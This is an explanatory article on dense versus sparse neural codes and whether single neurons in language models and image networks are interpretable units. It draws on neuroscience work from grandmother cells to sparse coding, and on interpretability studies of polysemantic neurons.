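# Dense and sparse coding in neural networks, and the case against interpreting single neurons

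## What are dense, sparse and local codes, and what counts as a neuron?

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple units. For a given input, each unit outputs one number, its activation. Training sets the strengths of the connections between units, but nobody decides beforehand what each unit will stand for. The trained network can represent a property of its input, such as a text being in Hebrew, with one unit (a local code), a few units out of many (a sparse code), or a pattern over most of the units in a layer (a dense code). Neuroscientists used these terms for the brain long before anyone could train a large network.

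Which code a network uses affects how people can study it. Interpretability researchers try to explain a network's outputs by its internal parts, and ideally each part would stand for one thing. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) reported that such parts seem rare in language models, and much of the field went on to replace neurons with units that a second, smaller network learns from the first one's activations. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) and *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) argue that neurons are usable parts after all. The disagreement is mostly about facts, but some of it arises because "sparse" has at least four meanings here and "neuron" does not mean the same thing in every network.

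### From local to dense

In a layer of units that are each either on or off, a local code uses one unit for each item. *Sparse coding in the primate cortex* (Földiák, 2002) gives the example of a computer keyboard, which has one key per character. The ASCII code for the same characters is dense because each character is a string of ones and zeros, and no single digit identifies it. Földiák puts both codes on one scale, the activity ratio, which is the fraction of units active at any one time. The scale stops at about one half because, above that, switching every active unit off and every inactive unit on keeps all the information and leaves fewer units active (Foldiak and Endres, 2008, *Sparse coding*).

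A sparse code has a low activity ratio, but its items share units. Zylberberg and DeWeese (2013), in *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes*, call the boundary between sparse and dense activity open to interpretation. Masquelier and Kheradpisheh (2018), in *Optimal Localist and Distributed Coding of Spatiotemporal Spike Patterns*, note that a code is local if each unit responds to only one kind of item, even if many units respond to the same kind. The last layer of an image classifier is local by design, because training assigns one unit to each category, while earlier layers can learn any kind of code.

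The codes differ in how many items they can distinguish. With 100 units, a local code can distinguish 100 items. A code that turns on exactly five units per item has C(100,5) patterns, the number of ways to choose five units out of 100. A dense code that allows every combination has 2^100 patterns.

| | Local | Sparse (five on) | Dense (about half on) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct patterns | 100 | 75,287,520 | 2^100, about 1.27 × 10^30 |
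| Units that two random patterns share | 0 | 0.25 on average | 25 on average |
| Patterns that fit one active unit | 1 | 3,764,376 | 2^99 |

Units with more than two levels allow even more patterns. If each of N units has M distinguishable levels, a dense code has M^N patterns, as Beyeler, Rounds and colleagues note in *Neural correlates of sparse coding and dimensionality reduction* (2019).

The dense code's greater capacity comes with more overlap between patterns. Each of the five active units in one sparse pattern has a 5% chance of being active in another, so two sparse patterns share 0.25 units on average, and 77% of random pairs share none. Two dense patterns share about 25. The problem is worse when several items are present at once. Five random dense patterns superimposed turn on about 97 of the 100 units, and one in eight of all possible dense patterns fits inside the result. Földiák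 calls such unintended matches "ghost" items. Five superimposed sparse patterns turn on about 23 units, and only one in roughly 2,200 five-unit patterns fits inside those.

Some overlap is useful, though. In a local code, two items share no units, so nothing learned about one carries over to the other. Dense codes generalize, but new learning disturbs old associations, and most of their vast capacity goes unused because no system encounters 2^100 different things. Földiák concludes that sparse codes keep most of the advantages of both, and adds that a single layer of connections is more likely to be able to learn the right output from them.

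The last row of the table matters most for anyone trying to read a code one unit at a time. In the local code, an active unit identifies the item. In the sparse code, it leaves one pattern in twenty possible. In the dense code, it leaves half the patterns possible, which provides one of the hundred bits needed to identify the right one.

### Sparse across units, sparse across inputs

Population sparseness means that few units are active for any one input, while lifetime sparseness means that each unit is active for few inputs. In a table of activations with one row per input and one column per unit, population sparseness is a property of the rows and lifetime sparseness is a property of the columns.

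A code can have selective units without being sparse, and vice versa. Suppose all 100 units switch on together for one input in twenty and otherwise stay silent. Each unit is selective, but the code isn't sparse because all 100 units are active whenever any of them is. Foldiak and Endres use perfectly correlated units like these to show that selective units do not guarantee a sparse code. Or suppose the same five units switch on for every input. The response to each input is then sparse, but those five units aren't selective and the other 95 never respond.

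Averaging hides the difference between the fraction of units active per input and the fraction of inputs that activate a unit. For on/off units, the two averages must be equal, because each is the number of ones in the table of units and inputs divided by the table's size. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes*, showed 2,250 natural images to two macaques while imaging about 1,000 cells of the visual cortex in each. In one animal, the average image made 0.49% of cells respond above half their own maximum, and the average cell responded that strongly to 0.49% of images. In the other, the figures were 0.42% and 0.41%. The low percentages are a finding about the cortex, but the two figures match because both average the same table.

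Graded activations need a formula. Layton and Steinmetz (2024), in *Accuracy optimized neural networks do not effectively model optic flow tuning*, use a standard one from the neuroscientists Vinje and Gallant:

s = (1 − a) / (1 − 1/N), where a = (mean of r)² / (mean of r²)

For population sparseness, r ranges over the activations of N units on one input. For lifetime sparseness, it ranges over one unit's activations on N inputs. When one unit out of 100 is active, a is 0.01 and s is 1. Five equally active units give an s of 0.96, and fifty give 0.51. A binary code with half its units active is the dense extreme on the activity scale, but its s is about 0.5 because s reaches 0 only when all units are equally active. Sparseness figures from different papers are therefore hard to compare without knowing which measure each paper uses. The ratio a is also a common measure, and it is lower for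 sparser codes. *The neuronal encoding of information in the brain* (Rolls and Treves, 2011) reports an a of 0.69 for one neuron in the macaque temporal cortex, which responded strongly to a few images and moderately to many more.

The formula also assumes that activations are never negative. If two units have activations of +1 and −1, their mean is zero and s is 2, which is outside its range. Firing rates in a brain meet this assumption, but neurons in current language models can have negative activations, so an analyst has to take absolute values or treat positive and negative activations separately.

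### Features, directions and axes

A sparse code can still be hard to interpret. Földiák compares two codes with the same activity ratio. The first assigns each item a few units at random. In the second, each unit stands for a meaningful property, and an item's pattern is the set of properties it has. Both codes identify the item, but only the second shows how two items are alike and gives a sensible pattern to a new item.

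Interpretability researchers call such properties features, but have found the term hard to define precisely. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and worked with the idea that a feature is any property that a sufficiently large network would represent with a dedicated neuron.

The activations of a network layer form a vector, a list with one number per unit, and Elhage and colleagues think of a feature as a direction in the space of such vectors. Suppose a layer has two units and the network represents "text in Hebrew" along the direction (0.8, 0.6). Hebrew text at strength 10 then adds 8 to the first unit and 6 to the second. The dot product of the activations with this direction recovers the strength: 8 × 0.8 + 6 × 0.6 = 10. If several features are present, their contributions add up. If the direction were (1, 0), only the first unit would represent the feature. A feature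 with its own neuron is thus a special case in which the direction lies along an axis. A layer can have more feature directions than dimensions if the directions overlap, an arrangement called superposition.

Whether there is any reason to expect features to line up with the axes depends on the architecture. For word embeddings, the vectors that represent words at the input of a language model, there is no reason to expect any single coordinate to have a meaning of its own. We could apply any invertible linear transformation to all the embeddings and build its inverse into the weights that multiply them, and the network would behave identically with entirely different axes.

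Applying a nonlinearity to each unit separately removes this freedom. The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns (3, −3) into (3, 0). If the vector is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (4.24, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating it back gives (3, −3). The result therefore depends on the axes. Elhage and colleagues call such axes a privileged basis and reserve the word "neuron" for them. They warn that a privileged basis makes it sensible to ask what a neuron means, but features may still not line up with the axes.

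In image networks, some researchers call a whole filter, applied across an image, one neuron, while others use the word for the filter's output at a single position (Feucht and Bau, 2024, *Neuron Interpretation*).

### A neuron in a current language model

A transformer language model keeps a vector x, called the residual stream, for each token (a word or piece of a word). Every layer adds its output to this vector. The architecture does not privilege the vector's axes over other directions. Each layer contains an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on one token's vector at a time. The neurons are the hidden units of the MLP.

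In older designs such a neuron takes the dot product of x with one weight vector and passes the result through a function like ReLU. Many current models use a gated form with two input vectors, "gate" and "up", and one output vector. One neuron works as follows:

1. It takes the dot product gate·x. Say the result is 3.
2. It applies the function SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)), also known as Swish. This leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones to nearly zero, dipping to about −0.28 in between. SiLU(3) is 2.86.
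3. It takes the dot product up·x, say −2, and multiplies. The activation is 2.86 × −2 = −5.72.
4. It multiplies its output vector by the activation and adds the result to the residual stream.

The output vector is fixed after training, and only the activation varies from token to token. A ReLU neuron can add its output vector or do nothing, while a gated neuron can also subtract it. If adding the vector makes some next word more likely, subtracting it makes that word less likely, so a gated neuron has two poles, which can have different functions. Which pole counts as positive is a convention, because reversing the signs of both the up vector and the output vector doesn't change what the model computes.

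Each pole can arise in two ways, because gate·x and up·x can each be positive or negative. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) built a tool that sorts a neuron's activations by these four sign combinations, and they examined one neuron in the last layer of the open model OLMo-7B. Its output vector pushes towards the word "again", while its gate and up vectors both point away from "again". The gate product was positive and the up product negative in 67.7% of cases, and the strongest of these activations tended to come before adverbs such as "meanwhile" or "instead". Both products were negative in 17.34% of cases, and the strongest of these activations came where "again" was a plausible next word, as after "once".

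The second group follows from the weights. When the residual stream already points towards "again", both products are negative, their signs cancel, and the neuron pushes the stream further towards "again". SiLU keeps that push small, so a list of the neuron's largest activations would not have included it. The other two combinations showed no obvious pattern. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, had compared input and output vectors in this way across whole models, to separate neurons that write to a direction they also detect from neurons that write to a different one.

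### Activations, weights and circuits

SiLU gives exactly zero only for an input of zero, so nearly every gated neuron has a nonzero activation on nearly every token, and counting the "active" ones requires a threshold. Zylberberg and DeWeese distinguish two measures of sparseness. One counts the silent units, and the other measures how much a few units dominate. A layer with many faint activations and a few strong ones scores low on the first and high on the second.

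Sparse weights are different from sparse activations. A unit with sparse weights has few connections of appreciable strength, however often it is active. Layton and Steinmetz trained one version of their network with an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the absolute size of each weight and drives many weights towards zero. They measured the sparseness of activations separately.

A circuit is a small set of units and connections that accounts for one behaviour, and it can be sparse even when the activations around it are dense. The forum post *Do we need sparsity afterall?* reports that neurons in the language model Gemma-2-2B exceed a threshold on 10–25% of tokens, far more than the half-percent in the macaques, but that small sets of these neurons still have large causal effects on particular outputs. The post makes only modest claims about how far this generalizes. Arora and colleagues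 claim more broadly that circuits built from MLP neurons are as sparse as circuits built from learned units, and dense activations do not refute this claim.

### What a good unit has to do

Tigges and colleagues name three ways in which neurons could have failed as units of analysis. Each implies a test for any candidate unit, whether a neuron or a learned replacement. A good unit is describable, meaning that a short description covers the inputs on which it takes extreme values. It is predictable, meaning that someone who has only the description can tell when the unit will activate on new text, and how strongly. It also accounts causally for behaviour, so removing or changing it alters what the model does in the way one would expect from the description.

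It is easy to pass one of the three tests while failing another. A unit that never activates is easy to describe and predict, but it has no effect on anything downstream. A layer's whole activation vector accounts for everything downstream of that layer, but no short description fits it. Feucht and Bau recount an example in which researchers compared the image regions that most activated units in a scene classifier with labelled objects, and found a unit for snow. Setting that unit to zero cut the classifier's accuracy on ski resorts by 9–10%. The example covers two of the tests, description and causal effect, but doesn't show how well "snow" would predict the unit's weaker activations.

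Tigges and colleagues find that neurons in a current language model exert most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. If that holds generally, a description of these two extremes could capture most of a neuron's effect on the output while leaving 94% of its activations unexplained.

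## What did the same dispute in neuroscience find?

Neuroscientists have argued since at least the 1940s about how many cells it takes to represent one thing. Their recordings have made the extreme answers implausible but haven't revealed a single code for the whole brain. Some cells in the human memory system respond to a particular person across very different pictures, though nobody has shown that such a cell responds only to that person. Many cells in the visual cortex respond to most images, in varying degrees.

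### Grandmothers, cardinals and assemblies

In 1940 the physiologist Charles Sherrington argued for a "million-fold democracy" of cells rather than a single "pontifical" cell on which the senses converge. In *The Organization of Behavior* (1949), the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that cells that repeatedly fire together strengthen their connections and so form a smaller group, called an assembly. In his account, the whole assembly can become active when only some of its cells receive input. Each assembly represents a particular thing, and one cell can belong to several assemblies.

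Recordings then made single cells look more important. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the primary visual cortex (V1) that respond to a line at one position and orientation, and they proposed that later areas combine such cells into detectors for more complex shapes. In 1967, the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski extended this hierarchy to the highest areas. He reasoned that because people notice faces and objects rather than lines and edges, these areas must contain "gnostic" units, each responsible for one familiar perception. He also predicted cells for faces and limbs, and Charles Gross and colleagues soon found face cells in the temporal cortex of monkeys. But each cell responded to several faces, and its firing changed when the head turned, so no single cell identified an individual.

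*The Value of Failure in Science* (Barwich, 2019) traces the term "grandmother cell" to a joke in a 1969 lecture at MIT. Jerome Lettvin told students about a fictional surgeon who cut out the cells that encoded a patient's mother and then moved on to grandmothers. In his story, several thousand cells encoded the mother. Neither Lettvin nor Konorski proposed the later caricature, in which each concept has only one cell and is lost if that cell dies. Barwich objects that the term never acquired a definite meaning. For example, it is unclear whether the cell would respond to any grandmother or only to one's own, and whether a voice or a smell would activate it. This makes it hard to say which recording would count against the idea.

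Barlow, in *Single Units and Sensation* (1972), gave a more careful version in the form of five "dogmas":

1. To understand the nervous system, one should study the interactions of single cells, not anything larger or smaller.
2. The sensory system represents the stimulus as completely as possible with as few active neurons as possible.
3. Development and experience match cells to patterns that recur in the input.
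4. A perception corresponds to the activity of a small selection of high-level cells, each of which stands for something about as complex as the meaning of a word.
5. A high firing rate means high certainty that the cell's pattern is present.

Barlow suggested that several cells together represent a scene, like a college of cardinals rather than a single pope, and that each cell has its own meaning. This is a sparse code with meaningful units, not a local code.

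The best-known statement of the opposing view came from work on artificial networks. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) granted that a local code is easy to understand and build because the structure of the network mirrors the structure of the knowledge. They thought this had led many people to assume that local codes make the best use of parallel hardware. In a distributed representation, each item is a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in representing many items. A brain might use such patterns because they have greater capacity and can generalize, but only recordings can establish whether it does.

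### Olshausen and Field's sparse code

Barlow's second dogma describes an optimization problem, and in 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, solved a version of it for natural images. They treated a small patch of an image, I, as a weighted sum of elements φᵢ. The elements are themselves small pictures, and they stay the same for every patch, while the coefficients aᵢ change from patch to patch. The algorithm looks for the elements and coefficients that minimize

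E = Σ (I − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ/σ)

where the first sum runs over the pixels. The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty on activity, with λ setting how much sparseness matters relative to accuracy and σ fixing the scale. For the function S they tried |x|, log(1 + x²) and −e^(−x²), all with similar results.

Each of these functions gives one large coefficient a lower penalty than two moderate ones with the same sum of squares. For example, the squares of (5, 0) and (3, 4) both add up to 25, but the penalties are 5 and 7 with |x|, and about 3.3 and 5.1 with log(1 + x²). If both pairs reconstruct the patch equally well, the algorithm selects the sparser pair.

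The algorithm alternated between two steps. For each patch, it held the elements fixed and found the coefficients that gave the lowest E. It then adjusted the elements slightly to reduce the remaining error, averaged over many patches. The 16 × 16 pixel patches came from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American Northwest. Olshausen and Field had filtered the photographs so that coarse patterns didn't dominate the error. The algorithm started with 192 random elements and settled after about 400,000 patches.

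Most of the elements it learned were short oriented stripes, each confined to one part of the patch and one range of spatial scales. Simple cells in V1 have similar receptive fields (the patterns of light and dark that activate them). The learned elements had an average bandwidth of 1.1 octaves and a length-to-width ratio of 1.3, compared with about 1.5 octaves and a ratio of about 2 for simple cells.

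The stripes come from the photographs, which are full of edges. An edge-shaped element can represent an edge with one coefficient, while single pixels would need many. When Olshausen and Field trained the same algorithm on artificial images made of scattered single pixels, it learned single pixels. Principal components analysis, which finds perpendicular directions of greatest variance, does not produce localized elements from natural images because it uses only the correlations between pairs of pixels, and an edge is a joint pattern of many pixels.

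The result shows that V1's receptive fields suit a sparse code for natural images, but not that activity in V1 is sparse. Olshausen and Field also left other properties of V1 cells unexplained, such as selectivity for the direction of motion. In *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons*, Zylberberg, Murphy and DeWeese (2011) point out that V1 also contains small unoriented receptive fields and long edge detectors, which the 1996 model did not reproduce well. They add that the model's learning rule needs information at each connection about the receptive fields of many distant cells, which a real synapse is unlikely to have. Their own network of 1,536 spiking units changes each connection using only information available at that connection, and it learned the full range of receptive field shapes. It represented a patch of 256 pixels with 75 spikes on average.

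Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, examined codes with more elements than the input has dimensions. Because these elements overlap, many combinations of them can produce the same image patch, and the sparsity penalty favors combinations with few active elements. Sparse autoencoders apply much the same objective to a neural network's activations, and interpretability researchers use the units they learn in place of neurons. In V1, though, the learned elements resembled the neurons, so sparse coding helped to explain why single neurons are sensible units of analysis.

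### The Jennifer Aniston cell

The strongest evidence for highly specific cells comes from people with epilepsy. To locate the source of their seizures, surgeons had implanted electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, which contains the hippocampus and is important for memory. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, showed eight of these patients pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects. The first session used about 94 pictures. Later sessions used three to eight different views of whatever had produced a response in the first. A neuron counted as responding if its firing rose more than five standard deviations above baseline, with at least two spikes.

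Of the 993 units recorded, some were single cells and others were mixed signals from several neighbouring cells. 132 units responded to at least one picture, and those units responded to an average of only 2.8% of the pictures. Fifty-one units responded across different views of the same person, building, animal or object. One of them responded to all seven pictures showing the actress Jennifer Aniston by herself, but not significantly to the other 80 pictures, which included some of her with Brad Pitt. A unit in another patient responded to photographs of Halle Berry, to a drawing of her, to photographs of her dressed as Catwoman and to the written words "Halle Berry". A face and a printed name have no shape in common, so this response must depend on something more abstract than the image.

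Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not conclude that one neuron codes for one person. Eight of the 51 units responded to two different people or objects. The sessions also tested only a tiny fraction of what the patients could recognize, and finding a picture that activated a cell so quickly suggests that the cell responds to other people or objects too. The day after the first experiment, the Aniston cell also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*.

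A cell that responds to only one of 100 pictures may still respond to many other things. Suppose a cell responds to 1% of everything a person recognizes. If an experimenter shows the person 100 of those things at random, there is a 37% chance that the cell responds to exactly one. It would then look like a grandmother cell, even though it would respond to about 100 things if the person recognizes 10,000.

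In *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (2006), Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues applied this reasoning to a larger data set of 1,425 units. They treated every possible response fraction as equally likely at first, then used Bayes' rule to find which fractions best fitted the number of pictures that produced responses in each session. The average estimate was 0.54%, or 1.2% when the threshold for a response was three standard deviations instead of five. If an adult recognizes 10,000 to 30,000 objects, a cell with a fraction of 0.54% responds to roughly 50 to 150 of them. The region has about a billion neurons, so each object activates about five million.

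The calculation assumes that all the cells have the same response fraction, and the data fit that assumption poorly. At 0.54%, about 16 of the 42 units in a typical session should have responded to at least one picture. On average only about eight did, although the number of pictures that drew a response was close to the prediction. Some cells probably respond more broadly than the average, while others have no part in recognizing pictures. Leaving out half of the unresponsive units raised the estimate to 0.9%. Other biases make the estimate too high, because electrodes miss cells that stay silent during the session and the experimenters chose pictures that the patients knew well. Waydo and colleagues therefore regard their estimate as an upper bound.

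*Distributed representation of visual objects by single neurons* (2015) reports that, across 432 neurons in the human hippocampus and amygdala, the average neuron encoded 26% of the objects, nearly fifty times Waydo and colleagues' estimate. In the hippocampus, 28% of neurons encoded several objects and 18% encoded only one. Lowering the threshold from five standard deviations to three only about doubled the earlier estimate, so a looser threshold seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. The neurons also encoded objects from several semantic categories. Aniston and Kudrow could both belong to one broader concept, such as the cast of *Friends*, but it is harder to find one that covers unrelated objects.

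### Does a selective cell make a local code?

In 2009 the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers used single-cell recordings to defend grandmother cells in *Psychological Review*. Critics had taken a cell's response to several faces as proof that it couldn't represent just one of them. Bowers replied that units in local models also respond to more than one item. In a well-known model of reading, each word has its own unit, but a printed word also partly activates the units for words with similar spelling. A weaker response to a similar item is therefore compatible with a local code.

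David Plaut and James McClelland answered that such a theory has to specify which things get a unit, and that Bowers had not done so. *The Theory of Localist Representation and of a Purely Abstract Cognitive System* (Roy, 2017) quotes McClelland asking whether the particular type of chicken he bought at the supermarket the evening before has its own representation in the brain. In their reply, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and Gabriel Kreiman placed local and distributed codes on one continuum, proposed that researchers measure sparseness instead of arguing over labels, and suggested that different brain areas use different codes.

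Roy sides with Bowers and calls a unit local if its activity can be interpreted without reference to other units. Much of Roy's evidence comes from cortical columns, in which neighbouring cells respond most strongly to the same thing, such as a line at one orientation. Roy concludes that there is no evidence for distributed representation in the brain, but this conclusion depends on counting only dense codes as distributed. By the standard definition, which Roy also gives, a code is distributed if each neuron helps represent more than one concept. A cell that responds to 50 objects meets that definition, however sparse its activity. Roy also quotes the neuroscientist Keiji Tanaka, who found that most cells in a high-level visual area respond to features of objects, so representing a whole object takes a combination of cells. That finding fits Barlow's cardinals better than the idea of one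 unit per object.

### How sparse is the cortex?

Selective cells in the memory system are weak evidence about vision. Zylberberg and colleagues describe the evidence on the cortex as mixed, with some reports of sparse activity, some of dense activity and some of both. The macaque recordings by Tang and colleagues fall at the sparse end. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (Karantzas, Franke and colleagues, 2026) reports a much wider range.

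The researchers recorded 453 neurons in V1 and 394 in V4, a mid-level visual area, while macaques looked at thousands of natural images. They then trained neural networks to predict each cell's response to an image and kept the 443 V1 cells and 205 V4 cells whose responses the networks predicted well enough. They used these "digital twins" to estimate each cell's response to 1.2 million images, far more than any animal could view. They measured sparseness by skewness, which is high when a few images produce strong responses and the rest produce almost none. In both areas, cells ranged continuously from highly selective to giving graded responses to most images. The skewness of the predicted responses correlated with that of the recorded ones at 0.54 in V1 and 0.66 in V4, so the twins are more reliable for describing the population than for describing any one cell.

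The cells with graded responses tended to have a higher baseline, meaning they fired steadily even when the screen was grey. Natural images both raised and lowered their firing rate. For many of these cells, Karantzas and colleagues found one visual feature that raised the rate and a different one that lowered it. Barlow's fifth dogma covers only the feature that raises it. A count of strong responses, like that of Tang and colleagues, also misses most of what such a cell does, which may partly explain why the two studies give such different impressions.

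Waydo and colleagues contrast their 0.54% with about 33% in the temporal cortex of monkeys, but part of that gap may come from how sparseness was measured. The monkey figure is the graded ratio a, which Rolls and Treves (1997) describe for a set of 65 stimuli. Weak firing raises a but never reaches a threshold of five standard deviations. In hearing, López Espejo and David (2023), in *A sparse code for natural sound context in auditory cortex*, tested how one sound changes a neuron's response to the next. They recorded 1,724 neurons in ferrets, and the average neuron showed an effect in 11.2% of the combinations tested. They call this code sparse too, because different neurons covered different combinations.

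| Cells | What the figure measures | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Macaque visual cortex (Tang and colleagues) | Images that drive a cell above half its maximum | 0.4–0.5% |
| Human medial temporal lobe (Waydo and colleagues) | Items that raise firing by five standard deviations, estimated | 0.54% |
| Ferret auditory cortex (López Espejo and David) | Sound combinations with an effect of context | 11.2% |
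| Human hippocampus and amygdala (*Distributed representation of visual objects by single neurons*) | Objects that a neuron encodes | 26% |
| Monkey temporal cortex (cited by Waydo and colleagues) | Graded ratio a | About 33% |

### Why mixed responses can be useful

Many cells in the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning and following rules, respond to combinations of things that an experimenter would prefer to study separately. This goes against Konorski's expectation that cells would become easier to describe further from the senses. Mattia Rigotti and colleagues argued in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (2013) that responding to combinations makes the signals easier for the receiving cells to use.

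Suppose an animal must press a lever for a circle under rule 1 and for a square under rule 2, and otherwise do nothing. Neuron x is active (1) for a circle and silent (0) for a square. Neuron y is active under rule 2 and silent under rule 1. A simple readout multiplies x's activity by a weight w₁ and y's by a weight w₂, adds the results and triggers a press if the sum exceeds a threshold θ. Each case that requires a press activates only one of the neurons, so w₁ and w₂ must each exceed θ. The square under rule 1 activates neither neuron, so θ must be at least 0. The circle under rule 2 activates both, so w₁ + w₂ must not exceed θ. But if both weights exceed θ, their sum exceeds 2θ, which is at least θ because θ is not negative, so no choice of weights works.

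The readout can solve the task if it also receives input from a neuron z that is active only for a circle under rule 2. The sum x + y − 2z is then 1 in the two cases that require a press and 0 in the other two, so a threshold of 0.5 separates them. A neuron that only added x and y would not help, because the readout can already do that. The neuron has to mix them nonlinearly, meaning that its response to the combination isn't the sum of its responses to the parts. Of the 16 ways to sort the four conditions into "press" and "don't press", the readout can produce 14 with x and y alone and all 16 with z.

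Rigotti and colleagues tested the idea on recordings from monkeys that had to remember sequences of two objects. When the animals responded correctly, the population's activity had close to the largest number of dimensions that the task allowed, so a simple readout could have separated the conditions in almost any way. The number of dimensions fell when the animals made errors, but this correlation doesn't prove that the loss caused the errors. Mixing also reduces the overlap between patterns, which reduces generalization.

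The locust's sense of smell shows that a cell can mix many inputs and still be selective. About 800 neurons, each of which responds to many odours, send signals to about 50,000 Kenyon cells, each of which responds to few. *Network architecture underlying maximal separation of neuronal representations* (Jortner, 2013) explains this selectivity with a simple model. Each Kenyon cell receives input from about half of the 800 neurons and fires when roughly 100 of those inputs are active together. If the wiring is random and each connection exists with probability c, two Kenyon cells differ on average in 2 × 800 × c(1 − c) of their connections. This number peaks at 400 when c is one half, the value physiologists measured. A high firing threshold then makes responses rare. A Kenyon cell mixes some 400 signals, but an experimenter who tests it with odours finds a specific detector, so whether a cell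 looks mixed depends partly on the variables used to describe it.

### How artificial networks differ

Some of the pressures behind sparse codes in brains have no counterpart in most artificial networks. The human brain makes up 2–3% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its oxygen, and spikes take a lot of energy. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie estimated in 2003 that the energy supply allows less than 1% of the brain's neurons to be active at a time. In an ordinary artificial network, multiplying by zero takes as much computation as multiplying by five, so an inactive unit saves no work unless the network or its hardware is designed to take advantage of it.

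Brains are also noisier than trained networks. The Aniston cell fired 4.85 spikes on average in the 300 milliseconds when it responded most, with a standard deviation of 3.59. Other cells have to act on signals this noisy, which is a reason for many cells to do the same job. A trained network computes practically the same activations every time it receives the same input, so later layers can use small differences that would be lost in a brain's noise.

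Interpretability researchers also have much better access to the networks they study. Waydo and colleagues recorded about 42 units per session from a region of a billion neurons and tested them with fewer than a hundred pictures. In an artificial network, a researcher can record every neuron on millions of inputs, then set any neuron to zero and run the same input again. Researchers still can't prove that a neuron responds to only one thing, because they can't try every possible input, but they would be much less likely to mistake a neuron with 50 or 150 unrelated triggers for a grandmother cell. Karantzas and colleagues gained part of this advantage in studying real neurons by experimenting on digital twins of them.

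The cells that signal in both directions closely resemble the gated neurons of current language models, which can add or subtract their output vector. A brain cell can't fire a negative number of spikes, so to signal in both directions it has to maintain a baseline firing rate, which uses energy. Karantzas and colleagues suggest that the benefit of signaling both ways is capacity, since one such cell can do work that would otherwise take two. An artificial neuron can produce negative values without maintaining a baseline.

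## What is the evidence that single neurons respond to unrelated things?

Interpretability researchers call a neuron monosemantic if it responds to one feature and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, gives the example of a monosemantic neuron for "blue", which would activate strongly wherever the word "blue" appears and hardly at all elsewhere. Changing its activation would move the model's output towards or away from blue things. The review reports that real neurons often respond strongly to several concepts that people see as unrelated. Much of the evidence dates from before 2025 and comes from image classifiers and from language models far smaller than today's. It leaves little doubt that many neurons are polysemantic, but estimates of how polysemantic they are depend heavily on the method.

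### Random directions and rotated axes

A common way to interpret a neuron is to find the images that activate it most and look for something they share. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) applied the same method to random directions. If φ(x) is the vector of a layer's activations on an image x, the activation of neuron i is the dot product of φ(x) with a vector that has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. The dot product of φ(x) with a random vector also gives one number per image, but it combines the activations of all the neurons in the layer.

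Szegedy and colleagues compared the images that produced the highest activations for single neurons with those that did so for random directions in activation space. They used a network that recognized handwritten digits and the image classifier AlexNet. The images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as those for a neuron. For example, one neuron responded most to digits with a round lower stroke, and the top images for one random direction were digits with a round upper stroke. The researchers concluded that the meaning lies in the whole space of activations and that single neurons are no better than random directions for finding it.

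They had judged this by eye, from a few rows of images. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, used a score instead. They collected images in which people had outlined or labelled about 1,200 visual concepts, including objects, textures and colours, and compared each unit (a whole filter) with each concept:

1. They set a threshold that the unit's activation exceeds at only 0.5% of image positions.
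2. They marked the parts of each image where the activation was above the threshold.
3. They divided the area where the marked and labelled regions overlap by the total area that the two regions cover.
4. If this ratio was above 0.04, they counted the unit as a detector for the concept.

Bau and colleagues applied the test to 256 units in a late layer of AlexNet, which they had trained to recognize places. They then randomly rotated the layer's activations and repeated the test. The rotated axes detected 80% fewer distinct concepts, and smaller rotations caused smaller losses. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) reports significant drops in the number of concepts detected after rotation in two networks. Rotation destroys no information, since the next layer could undo it.

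The two results conflict less than they seem to. Szegedy and colleagues asked whether the top images had anything in common, an easy test to pass. Bau and colleagues asked whether a unit matched a concept people had named in advance, and the network's own axes did much better than random ones. This is good evidence that the axes are special, but not that each unit has one meaning. When the marked and labelled regions are equally large, a ratio of 0.04 means only 7.7% of the marked region lies on the concept. Some units also passed the test for several concepts, and Bau and colleagues kept only the best match for each unit.

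### Cat faces and car fronts

Researchers can also generate an image that activates a neuron as strongly as possible, a technique called feature visualization. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) reports that doing this for one unit near the end of an image classifier produced a hybrid of a yellow dog and a bathtub. Hidden units in that part of the network tended to respond to a variety of concepts, unlike the units in the final layer, where the code is local by design.

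*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known mixed neuron, which is in the image classifier InceptionV1 and responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Feature visualization produced separate images of whiskered faces, furry legs and shiny car fronts, which suggests that the neuron isn't detecting something subtle that cats and cars share. Olah and colleagues saw such neurons as a major obstacle to tracing circuits. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships.

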